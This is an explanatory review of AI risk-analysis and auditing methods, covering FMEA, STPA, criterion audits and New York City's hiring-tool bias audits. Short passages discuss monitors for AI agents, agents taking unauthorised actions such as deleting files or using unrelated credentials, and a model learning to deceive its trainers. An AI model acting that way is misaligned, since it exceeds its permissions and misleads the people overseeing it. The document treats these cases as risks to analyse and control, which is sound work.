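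The individual scores are also uncertain, because teams often lack data on how frequently failures occur and rely on experts, whose judgements differ. Mercolli and colleagues recommend that people from several professions score the failures together, and they warn against using their own illustrative numbers in a real hospital.

An auditor can at least check whether the scores are consistent with one another. In the table, the causes of a faulty prediction have occurrence scores of 1, 2 and 3, but faulty AI output has a score of 6 as a cause of misinterpretation. Since doctors can't be misled by faulty output more often than the AI produces it, an auditor would want to know why it was scored 6.

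Some researchers have tried using machine learning to make the scores more consistent. Younus and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which models trained on 1,532 recorded failures predicted the experts' ratings with precision and recall between 86.6% and 93.2%. Such a model can save time and apply the experts' rating habits more consistently, but it doesn't justify multiplying the ratings.

### Putting severity first

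Another approach is to consider severity first. The US military method, as the Reliability Analysis Center describes it, classifies each failure mode by its impact on the mission and on the safety of people and equipment. A team can then require action on every catastrophic failure, however rare it seems, and use occurrence and detection to set priorities within each class.

The classes need to be broad. If the hospital ranked its failures strictly by severity score, seven failures with a score of 10 would come before the non-robust model, which has a score of 8. A broad class for anything that could lead to the wrong treatment would include all eight failures.

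Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, use four classes to sort the problems that automated monitors find in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They assess severity, probability and, in place of the detection score, exposure, which is how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. A person must review every catastrophic or critical failure, while marginal and negligible ones are tracked automatically or left for periodic checks.

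They tried this on an early-stage agent system that processed accounting documents, some of which contained deliberate errors. Over 220 runs, the rules sent 243 critical findings to people and 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking, so people reviewed about one finding in 43. But the monitors could not distinguish the documents with deliberate errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference. Sorting by severity only reduces the work of handling failures that have already been found.

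### Where FMEA enters SMACTR

SMACTR auditors begin the FMEA during mapping, update it with the test results and finalise it during reflection. Raji and colleagues want them to start from known problems. Auditors find these by reviewing the literature, interviewing designers, engineers and managers, and reading the documentation for the datasets and models. A failure can be a breach of one of the company's AI principles even when every component works as designed, as when the photo booth doesn't respond to an unsmiling customer.

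Raji and colleagues leave the format of the analysis open and set no scoring scales. Two audit teams could therefore rank the same product's failures differently. When Raji and colleagues proposed the framework in 2020, they knew of no earlier use of FMEA to examine ethical risks in AI products at production scale, so auditors had no established scoring scale to use.

SMACTR's ethical risk analysis chart combines only likelihood and severity, which makes it closer to the 1980 military standard than to the RPN. Leaving out detection avoids one uncertain score, but it can change the order of priorities. If the hospital multiplied only occurrence and severity, the non-robust model would drop from first place to fourth.

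The omission could matter for the photo booth as well. Customers will complain immediately if the camera jams, but if the smile detector works less well for one group, each customer sees only their own failed picture, and the owner may not notice the pattern for months. Auditors who use the chart to decide what to fix would need to record separately how easily people would notice each failure.

### Versions for machine learning

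In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply process FMEA to the development of machine learning models. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles. They argue that safety standards call for rigorous analysis of machine learning but give little guidance on how to do it. Their template divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model.

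The template keeps the usual columns for severity, occurrence, detection and RPN. Schmitt and colleagues change four others:

- The process step column lists the eleven steps of machine learning development.
- The failure mode column is already filled in with likely failures at each step.
- The cause column contains possible causes of those failures.
- The controls column suggests good practices that might prevent them.

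A team uses guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" to find causes of failure. For example, applying "missing" to data cleaning and transformation can help the team identify poor handling of missing values, which can bias the model. The suggested control is a standard procedure for cleaning data. Other entries cover problems that testing the finished model might not explain, such as data collection so slow that a vehicle's model is trained on data from the wrong season.

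Ready-made entries give an inexperienced team a starting point, but the suggested controls are not always adequate. For poorly chosen input features, for example, the template recommends documenting every transformation of the data. These records would help engineers find the mistake later but would not prevent it. An auditor should ask whether a control has reduced the risk before accepting a lower score. The template also puts validation on unseen data after deployment, so a company that wanted to use the results in a launch decision would have to validate the model earlier.

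Schmitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had yet to demonstrate the method's benefits in practice. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), presents applications to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. It adds a "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system, and a step covering how the team creates the correct answers or reward signals from which the model learns. It also provides scoring criteria specific to machine learning, because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous. Clearer criteria should help two teams give the same failure the same score, although the scores remain ordinal.

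### Versions for AI agents

Pan and colleagues propose an "AI-FMEA" that also covers systems which use tools, remember earlier work or cooperate with other AI agents. Their summary table has columns for the failure mode, its causes, the signals that could reveal it and the controls that could prevent or limit it. A further column gives the level at which the failure arises:

- **Technical component:** the model makes a wrong prediction, or a tool stops working.
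- **Operational loop:** the agent chooses the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory or keeps retrying without limit.
- **Agentic conduct:** the agent does something it has no authority to do.
- **Network and governance:** several agents lose information as they pass work along, or reinforce one another's mistakes.

One failure can span several levels. For example, an agent might delete the wrong files because its instructions were ambiguous and it had more permissions than it needed. Warning signs could include an attempt to use credentials unrelated to the task. Pan and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring confirmation for consequential actions, and making those actions reversible. They also recommend a separate mechanism, which the agent cannot switch off, to check each action before it takes effect.

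The extra levels draw attention to failures that a list of model errors would omit, although engineers disagree about how well any FMEA can capture failures that arise from interactions between parts. The column of warning signals is more informative than a detection score alone because it lists what the auditor should look for in the system's logs.

The AI-FMEA table contains no severity, occurrence or detection scores and no RPN, so a team would have to set its own priorities. Elsewhere in the paper, Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. This avoids the problem with ordinal scores if the team measures both quantities, but both are hard to measure. The team has to record how much the agent was used as well as how often it failed, because ten unauthorised actions are more alarming in a hundred tasks than in a million. Most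 agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a team that relies on a short trial without a serious incident could greatly underestimate the expected severity.

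## Is failure modes and effects analysis suited to AI systems?

If FMEA doesn't suit AI systems, SMACTR auditors may test for the wrong failures. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the method is unsuitable for AI. Her paper, published by the security company Trail of Bits, makes three main claims:

1. FMEA is a hardware technique, and hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure.
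2. Software and machine learning models fail systematically, because of how people designed them, so they have no comparable failure rate.
3. A system can cause harm even when no part has failed, and a method that looks for failed parts will miss this.

### Random and systematic failures

Hardware wears out, and radiation can make a circuit malfunction. A manufacturer can run many identical parts until they break and calculate the average time between failures, which gives an FMEA team a basis for its occurrence score. Even these figures can be wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

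Software doesn't wear out. Khlaaf gives the example of a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly use the same stored value at the same time. The fault may show up only occasionally, but its cause stays in the code until somebody changes it.

Suppose a lender's loan-screening model mistakes weekly pay for monthly pay. It will underestimate the income of every applicant who is paid weekly. If these applicants make up 5% of the total, the model gets 5% of incomes wrong. If the lender then advertises to warehouse workers and the share of weekly-paid applicants rises to 30%, the error rate also rises to 30%, although nobody has changed the model. An auditor can measure the error rate, but the measurement holds only for the current mix of applicants.

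Installing a spare, a common remedy for hardware failures, also does not work against systematic failures. If two independent parts each fail once in 1,000 uses, both will fail about once in a million uses. But two copies of the lender's model would misread the same payslips, so the second copy would add no protection.

Khlaaf explains that engineers of conventional software apply stricter development techniques where the risk is greater, rather than trying to measure random failures. This approach works less well for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

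However, a team can carry out an FMEA without any failure rates. Khlaaf says that software versions of the method typically apply to low-level industrial controllers, but the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), covers software in general and "processes including human action". It also treats ranking the failures as optional. The lender's team could examine the step "read the applicant's income", list "treats weekly pay as monthly" as a failure mode, identify the cause and correct the code without knowing how many applicants the mistake affects.

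Without a failure rate, the team cannot assign a sound occurrence score or calculate a sound risk priority number. Khlaaf's alternative has a similar problem. She ranks hazards by multiplying their probability by their severity, yet she concedes that nobody can quantify the novel failures of machine learning models as engineers do for control equipment. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, are more willing to use FMEA for advanced AI. One of their examples is a model that learns to deceive the people training it, and they rate the occurrence of this failure as "low but non-zero". The danger is worth investigating, but no measured rate supports their rating.

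### Harm when every part works

Leveson and Thomas give several examples of accidents in which no component failed. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to signal touchdown. The sensors were also expected to give false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. As a result, the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

In a less serious case, a rental company had fitted its cars in Washington state with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so drivers couldn't get them off the boat, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

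Khlaaf adds that a system can harm people by doing what its designers intended. A lender could commission a model that accurately finds customers likely to incur late fees. SMACTR's broad definition of failure would cover this case if the model breached one of the lender's principles.

An FMEA team could also have listed "touchdown signal arrives before touchdown" for the Mars lander, but the method would have done little to help them think of it. An analysis of the legs would have found them working normally, and an analysis of the software would have started from requirements that omitted the false signals.

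Khlaaf therefore goes too far in concluding that FMEA is unsuitable for AI, but she has good reason to say that it isn't enough. She notes that engineers meant FMEA to be one part of a broader risk assessment. For failures that arise from interactions, she recommends adding other techniques, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

### The four steps of STPA

STPA is a hazard analysis that starts from the losses people want to prevent and a model of who controls what. Leveson and Thomas, who developed it, divide it into four steps. To illustrate them, suppose the lender's screening tool estimates each applicant's risk of default and recommends approving or declining the loan. A human reviewer sees the recommendation and decides. Managers set the reviewers' hourly targets, and a separate team handles appeals.

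**1. Identify losses and hazards.** A loss involves something stakeholders value and aren't willing to lose. A qualified applicant could lose access to credit, a borrower could take on an unaffordable debt, and the lender could lose money. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst surrounding conditions. One hazard is that the lender declines applicants who meet its criteria. This may hardly matter to an applicant with other offers, but it could keep another from getting a home. Since hazards should be within the designers' control, the analysts treat the reviewers and the appeals team as part of the system, and the job market as part of its surroundings.

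**2. Model the control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of the controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. Reviewers can approve an application, decline it or request more documents. Managers control the reviewers through targets. Each controller acts on a process model, its picture of the current situation, which may be wrong. In the Mars accident, the computer's process model wrongly showed the spacecraft as being on the ground (Thomas, 2024, *STPA Introduction*).

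The diagram shows that the lender's managers can see which approved borrowers fail to repay, but not whether declined applicants would have repaid. They therefore can't tell from the repayment figures whether the model is too harsh on one group of applicants.

**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** For each action, the analysts consider several ways it could be unsafe:

- A controller doesn't take an action that the situation requires.
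- A controller takes an action that creates a hazard.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or continues for too long.

The reviewer might fail to request a missing document, decline a qualified applicant, or decide before an updated income record arrives. Managers might keep an old approval threshold long after wages have risen.

**4. Identify loss scenarios.** The analysts work out why an unsafe action might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect. Suppose an applicant has just moved to a better-paid job, but the credit agency's record still shows her old salary. The model processes the record correctly and recommends declining the loan. The reviewer's screen doesn't show the record's date, he has four minutes per case, and he would have to justify any disagreement with the model in writing, so he accepts the recommendation. The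 appeals team later reverses the decision but doesn't tell the engineers who maintain the model, so the same thing happens to the next applicant with an outdated record.

This scenario could occur even if everyone followed the lender's rules. To prevent it, the lender could display the date of each record, give reviewers more time and send the engineers a monthly count of reversed decisions.

### A real welfare tool

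de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied STPA to a tool that works in a similar way. A Dutch city uses Avola, a program that encodes welfare law as a set of rules, to advise caseworkers on whether people are eligible for benefits. The researchers drew a preliminary map of the system, based largely on the city's public register of algorithms. Six people from the city administration, ombudsman offices and civil society organisations then added what was missing.

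In one of the resulting scenarios, a citizen's data is out of date, Avola makes a wrong recommendation, and a caseworker who trusts the program too much accepts it. In another, the city handles complaints one at a time and never notices that several have the same cause. The city's own impact assessment makes the second scenario more plausible, because the response to its question about error metrics was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

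Avola applies written rules and doesn't learn from data, so these problems don't depend on an unpredictable model. However, the scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers didn't consult Avola's developers. The ombudsman staff also had reservations about the map, because they care more about how a decision affects a citizen than about how the system works.

An STPA also depends on a good choice of losses. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) adapts the method to AI ethics, with a system that shortlists job applicants as its case study. One of its example losses is the loss of documentation of an algorithm's decisions, and the matching hazard is that nobody obtained this documentation. The hazard restates the loss, and neither would lead an analyst to consider applicants who are wrongly rejected.

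Choosing which losses to prevent can be harder for AI than for aircraft, because people agree that a plane shouldn't crash but often disagree about what counts as algorithmic harm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on a system that predicts sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin system and text-to-image tools. They found that the main concepts and steps still applied, but that analysts had to adapt them to features such as opaque models and complex outputs.

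### The loan tool in an FMEA

An FMEA of the loan tool would follow an application from one step to the next. The table compares some likely entries with those from the STPA.

| Stage | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving records | The income record is missing or out of date | The reviewer decides without knowing the record's age |
| Scoring | The model treats weekly pay as monthly | The reviewer declines a qualified applicant because the score is wrong |
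| Review | The reviewer accepts a wrong recommendation | Managers set targets that leave no time for checking |
| Notification | The system doesn't send the decision | The decision arrives too late for the applicant to borrow elsewhere |
| After the decision | Nothing, unless the team lists monitoring as a step | Managers receive no feedback about declined applicants |

Both lists include the reviewer's mistake. The FMEA is better at catching ordinary faults, such as a letter that never goes out, because the team has to examine every step. The STPA explains more fully why a competent reviewer might make the mistake, and it covers managers who never handle an application. A thorough FMEA team could find the same problems, but only if it thought to include "set targets" and "monitor outcomes" as steps in the process.

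STPA doesn't estimate how likely each failure is. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the results by the losses they could lead to, which avoids unreliable occurrence scores. But if dozens of scenarios could all end with a qualified applicant being refused credit, an auditor with one week can't use the ranking to decide which to test first.

### What practitioners thought

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* reports on interviews about FMEA and STPA with 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022. The participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, mostly as researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre, and STPA using a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by ten minutes of discussion.

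Participants liked the structure that FMEA and STPA offered. Some found FMEA similar to exercises they already did, but noticed that it gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a model. They valued STPA for starting with stakeholders and losses and for placing the model within a larger decision process. One ethicist warned that any diagram of control and feedback would have to replace social phenomena with inadequate proxies.

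Participants had some difficulties with both methods. They struggled to see how to break a large model down into functions for an FMEA or draw a control structure for it in an STPA. They also wondered how either method would work for a model with no defined use. One research scientist said they often couldn't tell whether a future risk was 10% or 90% likely, which supports Khlaaf's doubts about failure rates.

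The main obstacles were organisational. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a risk analysis can delay a launch. One product manager thought companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work. Participants expected STPA to require more coordination between teams, and they wanted concrete evidence that it worked before trying it.

These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, and nobody in the study carried out a full analysis. The interviews are therefore better evidence of whether companies would adopt the methods than of how many problems the methods would find.

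### Both methods on one product

In a follow-up, *Beyond the ML Model*, several of the same researchers applied both methods to a text-to-image tool for artists. They gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight industry experts, then examined three parts of the product's development and use.

| Part examined | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
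|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist's use of the tool | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals don't mean that the methods are equally thorough. The researchers didn't try to make every list exhaustive, and some problems appear under both methods.

The FMEA's results are surprising given Khlaaf's argument. Of the 22 failure modes in data preparation, 12 had clear social or ethical implications. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words or words used mainly by particular social groups, which would make the finished tool work less well for artists from those groups. The researchers found this design error without using a failure rate or detailed knowledge of the model.

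The STPA identified the same problem with the filter, along with communication failures between teams. For instance, the team responsible for ethical risks might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. The product team might also never see the results from the filter that checks finished images, and so set the wrong limits on the model.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at a much lower cost. They developed the method, so independent evidence matters. The text-to-image study supports the claim that STPA finds additional kinds of problems, but not the claim about cost, since the lead author spent about as long on each method. The study is weak evidence on both points, because the same person led all six analyses and nobody could check the predictions against failures that had not yet happened.

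### What each method needs

An FMEA team needs a list of the system's parts or the steps in a process. People who know one product well can usually write this list. The text-to-image researchers suggest that the group preparing the training data could do its own FMEA.

An STPA team needs a model of control and feedback. The model can start with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, with detail added as the design develops. But someone has to understand how the teams and components fit together. The researchers recommend starting STPA before FMEA because changing how a system's parts interact is often harder than changing a single part.

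Either method can go wrong if it starts from an inaccurate description of the system, and companies may not have a description. A research scientist in the interview study said it was very difficult to get people to "write down a model of the entire system". The lender's engineers could probably list the steps in their screening tool from memory. But to draw its control structure, they would also have to ask the managers how they set the reviewers' targets and the appeals team what happens after it reverses a decision.

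## What changes when the auditor is independent of the company?

An internal auditor who follows SMACTR can ask the engineers for whatever is missing, but judges the product by the company's own principles and reports to managers who may want to launch it. Khoa Lam and five colleagues propose an external counterpart, the "criterion audit", in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. In a criterion audit, an outsider checks a system against requirements from a law or published standard, then makes the outcome public.

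All six authors work for BABL AI, a for-profit firm that has used the method since 2022 to audit hiring tools in New York City, so they know how such audits go in practice. They acknowledge that their firm benefits if more companies need audits.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues define a criterion audit as a "criteria-based independent external evaluation" of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a regulation. The criteria are conditions that the auditor can observe or verify, and a system complies only if it meets all of them. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion. For example, a criterion could require the company to have calculated a selection rate for each group. The auditor can accept a fee from the company only under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

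A criterion audit must have four features:

- The criteria are standardised, and anyone can read them.
- The purpose is to measure compliance with a particular normative framework, or to provide assurance about it.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and follow professional standards of ethics and quality.
- The public can see at least some of the results.

The third feature was mostly an aspiration in 2024. Lam and colleagues concede that auditors still learned largely on the job, and one of the few training programmes they cite is on BABL AI's own website.

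The audit itself has five procedures:

1. **Target scoping:** the auditor learns how the system works and how people use it, through a questionnaire or interviews with staff.
2. **Documentation submission:** the company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor asks for more if necessary and forms an initial opinion.
3. **Evidence verification:** the auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading communication logs or watching an employee repeat a calculation, and then reaches a final opinion.
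4. **Publication of the report:** the auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may review the report beforehand, but only for factual errors and important omissions.
5. **Certification:** the system receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

The first two procedures resemble SMACTR's mapping and artifact collection, but SMACTR auditors can write missing documents themselves. A criterion auditor who did that would be checking their own work. SMACTR ends in a mitigation plan that the company can keep private, while a criterion audit produces a public verdict.

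Fixed criteria make audits easier to compare, but they can exclude serious problems. The New York law covers race and sex, for example, so a hiring tool that wrongly rejected disabled applicants could still pass every statistical test in the audit.

### Testing the system or checking the company's tests

A criterion auditor can work in two ways. In a direct assessment, the auditor tests the model or interviews the people it affects. In an indirect verification, the auditor examines how well the company did its own testing. Suppose a company wants to know whether its hiring tool favours men. A direct auditor would run the tool on a set of applicants and count the results. An indirect auditor would ask why the company chose its set of applicants and how it knew their sex, and might watch an analyst redo the count.

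Lam and colleagues designed their procedures for indirect verification. They argue that it is more efficient, since some organisations use hundreds of algorithms and may already have an internal audit team whose documents the external auditor can review. They also argue that it protects independence, because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be able to judge objectively how rigorous those tests were.

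The argument about independence is only partly convincing. People are poor judges of their own work, but that applies to the company too, and it has a stronger motive to find that its product is fair. A second auditor could review the first one's tests, so the company wouldn't have to do the testing itself.

Lam and colleagues accept that direct assessment may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. If a company analysed five sets of applicants and submitted the most flattering result, an auditor who watched the analyst repeat the calculation would see the same flattering number. Auditors might also select favourable data, a possibility that Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call "discrimination-hacking" in *Auditing the Audits*. Direct assessment therefore doesn't remove the problem, but it takes the choice of data away from the company. It is also supported by the accountants'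 rule that evidence is generally more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly.

Lam and colleagues allow auditors to combine the two approaches. An auditor could review most of the company's documents and rerun the most important test on applicants the auditor chooses. This is harder when the company has only leased the tool. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) note in *Null Compliance* that most employers lease hiring tools from vendors, and that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the underlying software and training data.

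### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* regulates "automated employment decision tools", which employers use to screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. Wright and colleagues call it the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

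The audit must include an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 of the men and 81 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 27%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.9. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

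US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break other laws against discrimination.

Some tools give scores instead of selecting candidates. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top candidates. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1, but an employer who interviews only the top 5% might still interview mostly men.

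Lam and colleagues turned the law into 14 criteria in three groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | It has defined the tool, the data, the groups and a favourable outcome, and has calculated the impact ratios and their statistical significance correctly |
| Governance | 3 | A committee or person is accountable for the risk of bias, has clear duties and has carried them out |
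| Risk assessment | 3 | It has completed a risk assessment that identifies the relevant risks of bias and evaluates them properly |

The law explicitly requires only the disparate-impact analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other two groups because they doubt a company can do this analysis well without them. In one of their examples, a hiring tool displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. A company that looked only at who received a passing score would miss this effect. If the company's risk assessment identified it, the auditor could ask whether the impact ratio accounted for page position.

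The governance criteria can also show whether anyone would act on a bad result, since they require the accountable committee or person to have influence over changes to the product. But employers don't have to choose an auditor who uses these criteria. Lam and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor, and say that little prevents auditors from attracting clients with audits that are easy to pass.

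### Defining the tool

The first of the 14 criteria is that the company must define the tool. If the tool has several automated components, the auditor also has to check that the definition is appropriate. The definition matters because the law applies only when a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, this happens in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
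- The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

As Wright and colleagues point out, two employers could use identical models and only one of them would need an audit. Even within one company, whether a hiring process needs an audit can depend on how the employer defines the tool. Suppose an employer's software scores each applicant's résumé and a recorded video, with each score counting for 30% of the decision and an interview with a manager counting for the other 40%. If the employer treats the scores as the outputs of two tools, neither outweighs the interview, and the employer could argue that the law doesn't apply. If it treats the software as one tool with a combined score, that score counts for 60% and the employer needs an audit.

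The definition can also change an audit's result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone, the whole decision process or something in between. Suppose applicants must pass a résumé screen and then a video screen, and women have an impact ratio of 0.85 at each stage. Both stages satisfy the four-fifths rule when audited separately. But a woman's chance of passing both is only 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72 of a man's, so the process as a whole fails the rule.

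A good auditor might notice that a definition is too narrow, but auditors never see the employers who decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues studied compliance in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They asked 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers and spend up to half an hour searching for each employer's audit report and notice to candidates. Most of the 391 employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample may not represent other kinds of work.

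| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents, but the others didn't necessarily break the law. An employer without a report might not use automated tools, might have decided that its tools weren't covered, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

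When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that it didn't think the law covered the tool. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found that some employers were avoiding the tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. The law may therefore have changed some employers' behaviour without producing an audit.

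Employers also have a reason to keep an unfavourable audit private. A fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, but a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a related study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

This might explain why the published results looked so good. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the related study said many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

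### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits by at least 11 audit firms. BABL AI produced 16% of the reports.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier finding less than it seems to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted in the 53%. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger sample.

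Even the favourable ratios were often uncertain because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the example above, suppose another 100 people had applied without stating their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would fall from 27% to 81 ÷ 400 = 20%, and their impact ratio from 0.9 to 0.68. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.51.

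Gerchick and colleagues made the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because it assumes that all the missing applicants belonged to the same group. When the researchers assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%.

The data had other problems. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors gave invented applicants random scores, which don't depend on an applicant's group, so the results showed nothing about the tool. Auditors may also pool data from several employers and many kinds of jobs, which makes it hard to see how one employer's use of the tool affects its applicants. If women did badly for warehouse jobs and well for office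 jobs, the combined ratio could still be close to 1. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of tools that can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

One audit firm declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool on any point. The firm may have audited leniently, or its clients may have kept their failures private. The criterion audit requires a public verdict, but such verdicts are less informative if companies can decide which ones the public sees.

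### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. This was unlikely to work well, because job applicants rarely know whether software has screened them or whether the law covers it. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the department's head told the city council that DCWP had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the city passed the law. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study that year.

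In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the audits that 32 companies had posted, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

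The complaints system was also faulty. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The news site Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints during the whole period, but that is poor evidence that applicants were satisfied when so many calls didn't get through.

DCWP and the comptroller both started from what employers had published, so their reviews couldn't show how many other employers should have had an audit. DLA Piper reports that DCWP has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including staff training, better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could show an inspector what score a tool produces, but the inspector would still need to ask recruiters how much weight they give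 it.

The department may now be better able to do this work. Another law firm, WilmerHale, reports in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) that a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The firm expects more aggressive enforcement across the department's work and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

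## What happened when end-to-end frameworks were tried on real systems?

Researchers have proposed many more frameworks for auditing AI than they have tested. Davis and colleagues began their review of system-level audits with 4,259 documents, most of which they found in database searches in November 2024. Of the documents they selected, 65.5% proposed an approach, and these included more than 28 different approaches. Fewer than 5% of the selected documents referred to an established standard or certification.

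A proposal can include a trial of its framework, so the share of untried frameworks is probably lower than 65.5%. But other evidence also suggests that trials are rare. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 review of responsible-AI tools, which three of them co-wrote. About two-thirds of the tools it reviewed came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

### A framework for third-party assurance

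Kim and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, set five requirements for their own framework:

1. It examines both the development process and its outcomes.
2. It covers every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
3. It gives clear instructions.
4. It leads to concrete recommendations.
5. It comes with evidence that it is usable and effective.

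They then designed four tools: a responsibility matrix, an interview protocol, a maturity matrix and a report template. An assessor from outside the system's team uses them in this order:

1. The assessor finds the people who filled six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. One person may have several roles.
2. The assessor interviews them about each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system. The responsibility matrix is a table of roles and stages that records how involved each role was at each stage, which helps the assessor decide what to ask whom. The interview protocol supplies the questions. For example, leaders have to say which alternatives to AI they considered, and deployers how they would know when to withdraw the model.
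3. The assessor collects artifacts, including the data, source code, models and documentation.
4. The assessor rates the process and the outcomes using the maturity matrix.
5. The assessor writes a report with grades and recommendations.

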